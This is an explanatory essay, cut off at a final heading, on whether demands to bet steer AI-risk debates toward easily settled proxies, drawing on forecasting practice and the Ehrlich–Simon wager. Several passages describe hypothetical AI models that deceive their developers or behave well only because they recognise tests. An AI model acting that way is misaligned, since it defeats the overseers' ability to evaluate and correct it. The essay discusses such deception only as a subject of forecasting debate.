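# Do demands to bet push AI debates toward questions that are easy to resolve?

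## What a bet requires, and what the AI disputes are about

Two people who disagree about a fact can bet on it by writing down what would prove each of them right. Once the outcome is known, the loser pays the winner. Bets have become a familiar part of arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because people on every side make large claims about the coming decades that nobody can check today. Someone who predicts that AI will remake the economy, kill everyone, or do neither can expect to be asked to bet on it. Some claims about AI are easy to turn into a bet, such as a claim that a model will reach a certain test score by a certain month. Others are very hard to turn into a bet, and critics think that demands to bet draw attention away from them.

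### The parts of a bet

A complete bet has a proposition, a date, a source of truth, a judge, odds and a stake. The first four make up the resolution criteria, the written terms that determine whether the bet resolves yes or no.

The proposition needs the most precision, and people often underestimate how much. Juan Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016 on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product (meat grown from cells) for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. One candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave its food away. An arbiter decided the bet but was still uncertain of the verdict afterward.

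Setting a date makes it possible for a claim to fail, since without one it could always come true later. Naming a source of truth prevents arguments about what happened, but it can produce the wrong answer. Gil's example is a market on a North Korean missile launch whose rules named the US Department of Defense as the source. The missile flew, but the department declined to confirm it on national security grounds, so the market resolved as "no". Gil calls such a question misaligned, meaning that its literal wording doesn't match its intent.

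A trusted judge makes precise wording less necessary, because the judge can settle whatever the wording leaves open. The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, which govern a public register of long-term wagers, give the foundation the final decision whenever the bettors disagree or one of them has died. Judging also takes effort. The large forecasting website Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, excludes any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, unless they consider it important enough.

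To agree to odds, bettors have to be precise about their confidence. A person who risks *a* to win *b* breaks even when the chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so someone who willingly risks $7 to win $1 is claiming that their chance of winning is above 87.5%. Long Bets allows only even odds, on the theory that a plain win or loss "helps force lucidity" in the terms. But under that rule, a person who gives some disaster a 20% chance has no reason to bet on it, since at even odds the sensible bet is against it.

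A stake gives both parties a reason to read the wording of a bet closely before they sign, though it does not itself change the wording. On Long Bets, each side stakes at least $200, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity.

### The betting norm

The betting norm is the expectation that someone who asserts a disputed claim should offer or accept a bet on it. The economist Bryan Caplan put it harshly on Econlib (2016), calling intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok (2012), supplied the slogan that many people now quote. Tabarrok's blogging partner Tyler Cowen worried that the requirement would tax ideas as well. Caplan replied, also on Econlib, that it mainly taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down under criticism.

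A reference page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the reasoning behind the norm, which is that a person offered a bet should either take it, because it makes money in expectation, or change their beliefs until it no longer does. The page lists exceptions, such as doubt about whether the other side will pay. It also says that LessWrong, a discussion site with many of the same readers, "has a culture of betting", and much of the AI argument happens on those two sites. One Alignment Forum post is titled *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever people can. In a LessWrong thread called *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, a commenter congratulated the poster on "putting your money where your mouth is" and in the same sentence wondered how the poster would operationalize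 the bet.

### Cruxes, proxies and the streetlight

Operationalizing a claim means restating it so that an agreed observation would settle it. Metaculus asks its question writers to apply a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant tell you definitively whether the terms came true? Metaculus expects the question "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" to do poorly on this test. The clairvoyant could see everything the AI ever did and still not know how to tell one goal from another.

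A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a party's view on the main dispute. In the Alignment Forum's definition, Bensinger, Arnold and gjm give the example of believing that it is raining, where one crux is whether you are outdoors and can see and feel the water falling on you. A proxy is a question people ask in place of a crux because it is easier to settle.

Proxies can work well. Gil points out, for example, that a market on an election can safely resolve on press reports because they track the count closely. A proxy's usefulness depends on how much a forecaster expects its answer to change their forecast on the crux, which researchers call the value of information (VOI).

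A proxy with little such value invites criticism as an example of the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because it gives him light, although he dropped them somewhere else. Garson O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a posting to a mailing list on American English, traced it to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. In that version, a man has lost a $2 bill on Atlantic Avenue but looks for it in Copley Square, where "the light's better". Social scientists have used the story since the 1960s as a warning about their own methods.

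### Three disputes about AI

Bets settle disagreements of fact, and the main AI disputes are largely of that kind. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on Lex Fridman's podcast made for and against worrying about AI. It found that the two camps disagreed much more about causes and forecasts than about morals. On existential risk, it traced the split to whether a complex system's behaviour follows from its design or emerges in ways its designers did not choose. The study covers only public arguments, which may differ from the guests' private reasoning.

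Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Optimists expect step-by-step improvements to today's methods to keep up with the systems' growing abilities. Pessimists expect methods that look adequate now to fail on systems that can tell when people are testing them, or that can act where nobody can correct them. Titles like *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggest that the disagreement continues. It is partly due to the word "alignment" covering several goals. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other goals ahead of preventing one must think a takeover implausible, which is a disagreement about facts.

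If the optimists are right, failures should become rarer and easier to fix as systems improve. If the pessimists are right, failures should persist, or should vanish from tests and reappear once a system has something to gain from them. Until then, a well-aligned system may look the same as a misaligned one that hides it well, and the failures could reappear late. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, discussed this in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. She is fairly optimistic about trying the major AI companies' plan to have AI do much of the alignment work once it is able to. But she thinks the time between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollably powerful systems could be a year or less.

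Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people disagree about how fast and smooth it will be. People who expect slow change, Cotra told Wiblin, point to the last 100 to 150 years, when electricity, radio, television and computers all arrived and growth in the leading economies stayed at about 2% a year. They expect that rate to continue with AI. People who expect fast change look further back, to growth of perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC and the jump at the Industrial Revolution. In their model, more people produce more ideas, and better ideas feed more people. AI systems and robots that could build more of themselves would create the same feedback loop without the human population having to grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the most extreme version of this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where AI goes rather suddenly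 from something like today's models to something as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

The two camps expect very different worlds in 2050. The mainstream view is that people will live slightly longer and have somewhat better technology, while Cotra sees a pretty good chance of a change as large as the one since the hunter-gatherers. Earlier signs would come from inside AI companies. Cotra would like to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, but companies were not reporting this when she spoke. Economic growth is more public but less reliable as a measure. One reader of the interview commented that AI now produces enormous quantities of video and art so cheaply that they add almost nothing to GDP. Steady progress before takeoff is also compatible with both views. When Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano tried to find something about takeoff they could bet on,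 they ended up with olympiad mathematics.

The remaining dispute is over the chance that deploying advanced AI ends in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable loss. The answer depends partly on the other two disputes, since badly aligned systems are more dangerous if a fast takeoff leaves no time to correct them. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters (generalists selected for a record of accurate short-range predictions), put it at 0.12%.

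In theory, a gap that wide makes a bet easy. If the concerned side risked $1 to win $19, which corresponds to a 5% chance, both sides would expect to profit. The obstacles are payment and timing. "Dead people can't get paid", as Gil puts it, so a forecaster who cares only about winning has no reason to bet on extinction. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) gets around this by having the optimist pay first and the pessimist repay a larger sum if the world still exists on the agreed day. Prepayment doesn't solve the timing problem, and for some sceptics timing is much of the disagreement. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that some of them see a real chance of catastrophe over the next 1,000 years, which is too long for anyone betting now to collect.

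### "Alignment is hard" as a bet

Suppose that someone says "alignment is hard" and a listener proposes a bet. They might draft terms like these:

- *A benchmark result.* On 31 December 2028, the best-scoring model on a named public test of whether models obey their developers' rules will still break those rules in more than 1% of cases, by the test maintainers' own figures.
- *An evaluator's finding.* Before 1 January 2029, a named independent evaluator will publish a report that a model in public use knowingly deceived its developer.
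- *A survey of experts.* In a named 2029 survey of machine-learning researchers, more than half will agree that nobody yet knows how to align AI systems more capable than humans.

A judge could settle the benchmark question in a minute, but its 1% figure does not come from the original claim. The question also leaves out everything a model does outside the test, including the case that worries pessimists most, a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. A pessimist and an optimist may well both expect excellent scores, which leaves them nothing to bet on even though they still disagree about alignment. Cotra, speaking of tests of what AI can do, described benchmark results as the easiest evidence to collect and the least informative.

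The evaluator question is about real conduct, which brings it closer to the dispute. But it cannot count deception that nobody detects, and it has the same problem as the missile market, because the event can happen without the named body confirming it. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to forecasting questions on technical subjects, describes a related fault called "trivial pathways", in which forecasters can work out the answer from something unrelated to what the question was meant to test. The guide's example is a question about when an AI will play Angry Birds better than any human, which turned out to depend on whether anyone with money and skill tried. On the evaluator question, a shrewd forecaster would study the evaluator's budget and how much access companies give it. Even a "yes" would show only that a model deceived its developer, not how hard the fault was to fix.

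The survey question is the closest to the wording of the claim, but it resolves on what researchers believe, and researchers are among the people who disagree. A bettor would have to forecast professional opinion in three years, who will answer the survey, and which of the several meanings of "alignment" respondents will have in mind.

All three questions could resolve "no" in a world where alignment is very hard, if models pass their tests, evaluators miss the deception and researchers relax. All three could resolve "yes" in a world where a few more years of ordinary work would solve it. Critics of the betting norm can object on this basis, and how much the objection should worry anyone depends on three other questions. The first is whether the norm changes what people discuss or only adds bets to a conversation they would have had anyway. The second is whether the substitutes carry enough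 information about the cruxes to be worth arguing over. The third is whether, when no agreed terms can capture someone's view, that is a reason to doubt the view or the person's sincerity in holding it.

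## The case that the demand for bets steers debate to proxies

A claim has to meet several conditions at once before two people can bet on it. Each condition is reasonable by itself. Critics of the betting norm worry about their combined effect, because together they act as a series of filters between the claims people make and the bets they end up with. The conditions are:

- *The question resolves soon.* Both parties have to be around, and still interested, when the answer comes.
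- *The outcome is public.* Someone outside the dispute can find out what happened.
- *Both parties accept a judge*, or accept wording so clear that the judge hardly matters.
- *The winner can collect*, and the money is still worth having.
- *The parties give different odds.* If both say 70%, there is no price at which both expect to profit.

When a claim fails one of these, the person who made it can decline to bet, which looks like evasion under the norm, or change the question until it passes. Shortening the deadline or replacing a hidden property with a visible one makes a question easier to settle. But each change can also move the question further from the crux, while the parties continue as if they were still debating the original claim.

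### Where the three disputes drop out

People mostly don't bet on how hard alignment is because the outcome isn't public. A system that hides its misalignment would leave a judge with the same records as a well-aligned one. It is also hard to find a judge, because many of the researchers best qualified to rule have already taken a position. The bets that remain are about test scores and reported incidents.

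Takeoff does better on publicity and judging, because a sudden jump in economic growth would be hard to miss. But setting odds is harder, because someone who expects smooth progress and someone who expects a leap in the 2030s can give nearly identical forecasts for next year. When Paul Christiano, who expects smooth progress, offered to bet Eliezer Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology, he allowed that their views might agree completely until AGI arrives. He thought this unlikely because, in his view, a slower takeoff means faster progress beforehand, with weaker systems already changing the economy before the strongest ones exist. If so, the two forecasts should separate at some point before takeoff, but possibly not early enough for a bet today to be worth much.

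The most obvious problem with betting on a catastrophe is that whoever predicted it could not collect. Paying that person in advance avoids this problem, but it can turn the bet into one about something else. In 2017 Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, to be repaid as $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists in 2030. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2017) that he saw this as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030 without any bet.

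Timing is also a problem for bets on catastrophe. The LessWrong post *You can't really bet on doom* describes someone who bets on collapse in 2028–2030, sees record economic growth instead, and loses the bet two years before a rogue AI causes the collapse. A bettor could bet on warning signs instead, but this does not help someone who holds a view considered in Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk*, that catastrophe may come in a single step, with no detectable difference between the day before and the day itself.

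The claims that pass every filter tend to be about benchmark scores, product releases and company revenue over the next year or two. Finding out how closely actual bets on AI fit this description would require counting them. Even if they fit closely, people may still discuss the claims that drop out. The norm steers debate only if the search for a bet takes up time and attention that would otherwise go to the crux.

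### Looking for a bet or looking for the source of the disagreement

The comments on *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, a January 2024 LessWrong post by Max H, mention the streetlight effect by name. A reader asked which two things a sentence in the post contrasted. The reply is almost certainly by Max H, since it explains the sentence in the first person.

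Max H's comment describes two broad ways to resolve an intellectual disagreement. People can look for concrete differences in their predictions and turn them into an experiment or a bet. This keeps the conversation "tethered to reality" almost automatically, but it can lead to "only looking in places where the disagreement can be easily operationalized". People can also explore what generates the disagreement by going over existing data and each other's mental models. For AI, that might mean asking how two people's beliefs about human behaviour led them to different starting views. This approach can address questions that are hard to operationalize, but Max H concedes that it "can pretty easily degenerate into navel-gazing". He says both are useful and declines to recommend one over the other.

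The comment describes a tendency without offering data, so it is weak evidence that the effect is common. The post gives critics stronger support. According to the post, people who argue about AI often disagree about what sort of disagreement they are having. Some see a lot of uncertainty that research and time will reduce, and think a careful reader of current results can see where things are heading a little early. Others think their opponents are confused about the nature of the problem, and that explanation could clear up much of the confusion now. A demand for a bet fits the first view much better. To someone who holds the second, it can look like a request to wait several years for evidence about something an argument could settle today. Max H admits that explanation "hasn't actually worked out so well in practice", which is a fair reason for the first group to keep asking for bets.

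### The Ehrlich–Simon bet

The best-known bet in public debate passed all five filters. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that population growth would outrun food and other resources. He later wrote that, if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. The economist Julian Simon believed that scarcity leads people to find new supplies and substitutes. In the journal *Social Science Quarterly*, Simon offered to stake $10,000 that raw materials outside government control would not become more expensive in the long run. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

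Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal on 29 September 1980. If the basket cost more than $1,000 after inflation exactly ten years later, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, and the real price of all five metals fell. Based on annual averages, tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by about 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

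The bet differed a good deal from the claims behind it. Simon's claims were about what would happen "in the long run," but the bet lasted ten years. Ehrlich had warned about famine and the end of England and ended up betting on metals, although he later wrote that he and his colleagues considered renewable resources a better indicator of the state of the planet. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data finds it hard to see why he agreed to bet on materials at all, given how much of his work was about food. The short deadline is easier to understand because, as Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* points out, at least one party to a long-run bet may not be around to pay or collect. Simon died in 1998.

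Ten years was short enough for the starting date to decide the winner. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet with the same five metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%, and he won 59.5% of the 25-year periods. The decade he and Simon bet on was among the 15 worst for him. According to Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon won eight of the ten periods starting in the 1980s, four of ten in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although the last group had not yet run for a full decade. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that Simon would also have won the 1980s on an index of 42 commodities.

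The 61.6% is not good evidence for Ehrlich's view of the world, because the 99 periods overlap heavily and hold only about ten separate decades of evidence. The terms also favour Ehrlich when prices are volatile. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, two $200 holdings become $400 and $100, and the basket is up 25% even though the two changes cancel out in proportion. Ehrlich would therefore win more than half the time if prices jumped around with no trend. Ritchie avoided this by scoring each metal separately, decade by decade, and found a roughly even split. She ended up closer to Simon's view because prices in recent decades were not much different from those of 1900, while the world was producing 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year.

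People still treated the bet as settling the wider argument. Kiel and colleagues found the story in most environmental economics textbooks, and noted that some political circles treat it as proof that resource scarcity is not an important problem. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), published days after Ehrlich's death, says that people have frequently cited the bet over the decades to portray environmentalists as misguided doomsayers. The critics' case is strongest here, because a ten-year change in five metal prices came to stand for the whole argument about population and resources.

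In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a rematch, with $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to get worse over ten years, including global temperature, carbon dioxide levels, cropland per person, firewood per person in developing countries, and deaths from AIDS. They gave a reason for each, such as that warming could bring more droughts and floods. Simon refused. He wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food output, and compared the offer to answering a prediction that Olympic performances will improve with a bet on the condition of the track.

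Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won the bets. According to Caplan's account of their results in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 and Simon one, and the data were inconclusive for the other three. Moving the deadline to the latest available data gives Ehrlich and Schneider nine wins and Simon three, with three unclear. On the measures Simon preferred, he would have lost only on skin cancer. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely bore out Simon's optimism. That conclusion depends on accepting his measures over Ehrlich's, and the two men disagreed partly about which measures to use.

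Caplan notes that several of the 15 predictions are just what one would expect if life keeps improving, since rich people burn almost no firewood. Simon and Ehrlich would have given similar odds on those items, so an observer would have learned very little from either result about who was right. Caplan blames the offer rather than betting itself, because anyone can propose terms so lopsided that a sensible opponent would refuse. He thinks a bet has force because both sides agree beforehand that the measure counts. But Ehrlich agreed to the metals while thinking that other things mattered more, and a person facing a public challenge can accept a measure for reasons other than believing in it.

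### A concept and its tests

An old problem in the philosophy of science underlies this history. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. Einstein had impressed him by showing that physicists had talked about events being simultaneous without asking how anyone would check. Bridgman accepted that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are therefore, strictly, two concepts. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in the 1950s that science would then need a separate concept of temperature for every kind of thermometer, and would lose the general laws that make temperature worth measuring. It would also be hard to say how one thermometer could be better than another, since each would be right by definition.

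Psychologists faced the same problem in measuring traits such as anxiety, which no single observation can establish. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a test by whether its results fit the whole network of a theory's predictions about the trait. Samuel Messick later described two main faults a test can have. It can leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, or its scores can vary for unrelated reasons. The metals bet had both faults, since it left out food and, as Kiel and colleagues point out, metal prices also move with business cycles, cartels and speculation. An alignment benchmark has the first fault if it misses what a model does outside the test.

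A bet applies Bridgman's rule by contract, because the claim means whatever the terms measure when deciding who pays. Bettors don't always accept that meaning afterward. In early 2014 Tyler Cowen bet Caplan that US unemployment would not fall below 5% in the next 20 years, and two years later it was 4.9%. Cowen conceded, but he noted that the share of people with jobs had barely moved and said he felt that he had won. Tetlock, in *This is how to settle public debates*, concludes that the wager "settled absolutely nothing". He still wants people to bet, but on many small questions at a time, which is close to what Cronbach and Meehl would recommend. Those questions need to be reasonably independent. Max H warns that someone who was surprised when human feedback worked to control GPT-4 should not be much more surprised when cheaper methods of steering the same model also work. A pessimist who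 lost bets on five such methods would have only about one bet's worth of evidence against their view.

### Which filters come from betting

Only bettors need to worry about collecting their winnings. A forecaster who publishes a probability of extinction needs no payout, and anyone can dispute the number. The need for a judge also comes mostly from betting, because a contract has to resolve to yes or no, whereas someone weighing ambiguous evidence can shift their estimate by a few points. People who can't agree on any evidence that would count against their views have a deeper problem that dropping the bet doesn't solve.

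The need for questions to resolve soon and publicly comes only partly from betting. Evidence that arrives in 2060 is no use to anyone deciding now, and evidence kept inside a company can persuade only the people who see it, whether or not money is at stake. But unlike other arguments, a bet also requires that the outcome be unknown when the parties agree to it. Ritchie changed her view by looking at 120 years of existing price records. Much of the takeoff debate similarly depends on how to interpret the history of economic growth, and people can make progress on that without waiting for anything to resolve.

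The requirement for different odds seems at first to limit all empirical argument. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. If next year's benchmark score is equally probable under both theories of takeoff, the ratio is 1, and the score would not be evidence for one theory over the other even if debaters abandoned the betting norm.

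Bettors compare their overall odds on an event, and two people can agree on those while disagreeing about what the event would show. Suppose an optimist thinks a future model is 80% likely to be aligned. The optimist expects an aligned model to pass a certain honesty test 90% of the time and a misaligned one to pass 40% of the time, so the overall chance of a pass is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. A pessimist thinks the model is only 20% likely to be aligned, and that either kind would pass 80% of the time because a misaligned model would recognise the test. The pessimist's chance of a pass is also 80%, so they have no reason to bet against each other on the test. Yet a pass would raise the optimist's confidence in alignment from 80% to 90% and leave the pessimist's at 20%, because they disagree about how often a misaligned model would pass. Someone who looked only for events on which their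 odds differed would miss this test.

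## The case that fixing terms sharpens a claim

The optimist and the pessimist who both gave a model an 80% chance of passing an honesty test could each say how often a misaligned model would pass, so anyone comparing their answers could see where they differed. People who argue about AI can rarely locate their disagreement this clearly at the start. Defenders of the betting norm think that trying to agree on terms helps them do so, and that much of the benefit comes before anyone stakes money.

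Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib, in *bets beat the market epistemically* (2021), that bets help by "clarifying contentions and raising the price of error". Raising the price of error requires a stake, but clarifying a claim requires only a second person who wants to know exactly what they would be betting on. Caplan thinks an isolated bet gives some support to the winner's side but doesn't prove anything.

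Caplan also thinks that a bet clarifies more than other ways of putting money behind an opinion. When Tyler Cowen asked how scholars would feel about having to reveal their investment portfolios, which Cowen called their real bets, Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that a portfolio bundles too many questions. Someone who holds an index fund is betting on economic policy, the economy's resilience and the average reward for risk all at once, and only as far as these affect share prices. A bet can isolate one question. Similarly, someone who buys shares in a chipmaker is betting on AI demand, the company's rivals and interest rates, and would learn little about AI takeoff from the result.

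That post does not discuss claims that nobody can settle. Caplan assumes that people can separate out the question they care about, which critics doubt in the case of alignment. He comes closest when he makes an exception for people who think out loud and then give way to constructive criticism. Robin Hanson, later an economist, had drawn a similar line in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), which proposed betting markets on scientific disputes. He wrote that people should have to "put up or shut up" only when they insist that something is true, not when they offer an interesting idea to think about.

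### One word with two meanings

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007) opens with the old argument over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person says yes, because it makes the air vibrate, and the other says no, because nobody hears it. Both would expect the same recording from a recorder left by the tree, so anyone who tried to write a bet for them would soon find that they had nothing to bet on.

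Fixing terms can also show how much of a disagreement about AGI comes from its definition. Suppose one person gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 10%. To draft terms, they have to say which jobs the system must be able to do. The first person means work done on a computer, while the second includes plumbing and nursing. The second person gives a 60% chance for computer work alone, so most of their disagreement came from defining AGI differently. Hanson expected markets to reveal such differences without a conversation. He argued that if two wordings of a claim traded at very different prices, that would show that traders saw them as separate issues.

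The best evidence that vague wording hides disagreement concerns words for probability. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the chairman and his colleagues had understood the phrase to mean. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%, though they had all worked on the text and agreed to it. He began to wonder whether the board had gone through five months of estimates without any real agreement.

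Later research has found the same problem among other readers:

- *Patients and clinicians.* *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies that asked people to turn such words into numbers. On average, "rare" meant 10% and "very likely" meant 84%, but individual readings varied widely around both.
- *Avalanche forecasters.* In a study of Scottish avalanche warnings, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. The lowest answer was 8 slopes in 100.
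- *Official scales.* According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% to NATO, 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% to the UN's climate panel.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, which draws on several earlier reviews, reports that each person tends to use a word consistently but that people differ substantially from one another, although some studies dispute the consistency. A speaker whose own usage is steady gets no hint that a listener's is different, so people have trouble noticing the difference by themselves.

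Defining a probability word helps readers much more when the definition appears beside the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 volunteers eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the authors meant. With no guidance, the volunteers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. When the official numbers appeared in brackets beside the word, the overlap rose to 66%. A link to a table of definitions, or a pop-up with the numbers, made little difference. An overlap of 66% is better than it sounds, because someone who answers 1–15% when the official range is 5–20% scores only 53%.

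None of these studies looked at arguments about AI, and they support using numbers more than they support betting. A forecaster who publishes "65%" removes this ambiguity without wagering anything. Betting does require a number, since nobody can set odds on "a serious possibility". But a number doesn't clarify the rest of the claim, so two people who both give AI takeover a 20% chance may have different events in mind.

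The word "likely" can also make a predicted date vague. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, found that people call the most typical value of a quantity "likely" even if its probability is low. Someone who says that AGI will likely arrive in 2032 may mean only that 2032 is the most probable single year, at perhaps 10%. A listener who hears "more likely than not by 2032" could dispute a claim that the speaker never made.

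When Kent tried to standardize the vocabulary, one colleague accused him of giving language "bogus precision". A related worry is that numbers push officials toward overconfident action. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2015) tested that worry in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numbers instead of words were less likely to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Kent did make an exception for important events whose odds analysts could not estimate at all, which he wanted them to call simply "possible". A critic of AI bets could argue that some catastrophes belong in that category.

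### Agreement about the next few years

People can also discover, while drafting terms, that they agree about the near future. One person might think AI will transform the economy within a year of matching human abilities, while another thinks the change will take 20 years. If they look for a bet on next year's AI revenue, then on how much software AI will write, they may find that their forecasts match. Paul Christiano allowed for this possibility when he offered to bet Yudkowsky.

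The two disputants have no bet to make because they give similar odds on next year's revenue, but finding this out can improve their argument. If each is nearly certain of their own theory, those odds are close to what the theories imply, so the revenue figure will be weak evidence between them. Neither can fairly claim a strong year as a victory. They can stop trading headlines and ask when their forecasts first diverge, and why. Yudkowsky's essay gives the same general advice, to keep in mind which difference in expectations an argument is about.

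Caplan thinks that the prospect of a bet also makes people say what they actually expect. In *What's Libertarian About Betting?*, on Bet On It, he imagines a norm that would hold public figures to their literal statements, and blames the lack of one for much political hyperbole. His favourite evidence is the 15-part rematch that Ehrlich and Schneider offered Simon. He writes on Bet On It that the offer contained none of Ehrlich's usual hyperbole, only "15 mild-mannered claims". If those were Ehrlich's honest expectations for the next ten years, they were much closer to Simon's than his books had suggested.

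But people choose terms to win as well as to express what they believe. By Caplan's own account, the study of the 15 offers found a mixture of bets that Ehrlich and Schneider could win and bets that were hard to measure. A mild list may therefore show only that Ehrlich and Schneider were careful bettors. It is weak evidence that Ehrlich had given up his long-run warnings.

### Terms that stay fixed after the event

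Suppose someone says in 2026 that AI will replace most programmers by 2029. In 2029, companies employ as many programmers as before, but most of them now spend the day reviewing code that AI wrote. The speaker says the prediction came true because the old job has gone. A critic says it failed because the people are still employed. The original wording allows both readings. If the two had agreed in 2026 to judge the prediction by a particular employment statistic, the speaker would have had to choose a reading before knowing which one would make the prediction true.

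Yudkowsky describes the same fault in the theory that a substance called phlogiston caused fire. In his telling, alchemists applied phlogiston only to what they had already seen, so the theory never let them predict anything in advance. Hanson's remedy for loose wording was to attach long notes to each claim, giving its motivation, examples, the intended meanings of its words and the criteria for judging it. He also wanted claim writers to earn royalties, so that they would compete for a reputation for clear wording.

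Even very narrow terms can leave room for disagreement. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction markets paragraphs to ponder* (2026) quotes an account of a nine-day dispute over a bet that depended on the word "Donk" in a video. Nobody heard the word when the video first went out. A voting system that its makers call a "decentralized truth machine" was responsible for the verdict, and dozens of angry bettors claimed that someone had manipulated the vote. The written terms had shifted the argument from what the claim meant to who got to rule on it.

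Fixed terms also settle less than defenders sometimes suggest. They determine who pays, but they can't stop the loser from deciding that the measure was a poor one, as Cowen did after losing the unemployment bet. Caplan finds this ridiculous when both sides accepted the measure beforehand. Such a dispute is still an improvement on the argument about programmers, because everyone can see that the loser is now arguing about something else.

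### A theory that forbids nothing

Yudkowsky's central advice is to ask what a belief predicts and, better still, what it rules out. In his invented example, a literature professor calls an author "retropositional" because the books show "alienated resublimation", and can explain each term only by the other. A student can pass a quiz on these terms without expecting anything in particular from the books, and Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating".

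An AI optimist might hold that ordinary engineering will solve alignment as problems come up. They could count a well-behaved model as support for this view, but also a model that lies to its users, because finding faults is how engineering works. Someone proposing a bet would ask how many years the same fault could persist before the optimist became worried. The optimist may have a good answer, or may realize that no number of years would worry them. Pessimists can also treat any result as support, if they count bad behaviour as misalignment and good behaviour as concealment.

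The essay allows beliefs about things nobody can see, as long as they limit what we expect to observe. Someone on a tall roof who believes that gravity accelerates objects at 9.8 metres per second squared and that the building is about 120 metres high can predict that a dropped bowling ball will hit the ground in about five seconds. Nobody sees the acceleration or the height directly, but the two beliefs together rule out a crash after two seconds. A belief in hidden misalignment could meet the same standard if it made some observation less likely.

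A belief can pass Yudkowsky's test without being bettable, because the experience it prohibits can come late or to only one person, and no judge has to confirm it. The claim that uncontrolled superhuman AI would kill everyone rules out a future in which such systems run freely for decades while people flourish, but someone who bet on the claim and was right could not collect. Asking for a bet is therefore a useful way to find out whether a theory is empty, but failing to agree on terms doesn't prove that it is. Whether that failure counts against the speaker's sincerity is a separate question.

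### Claims that resist every wording

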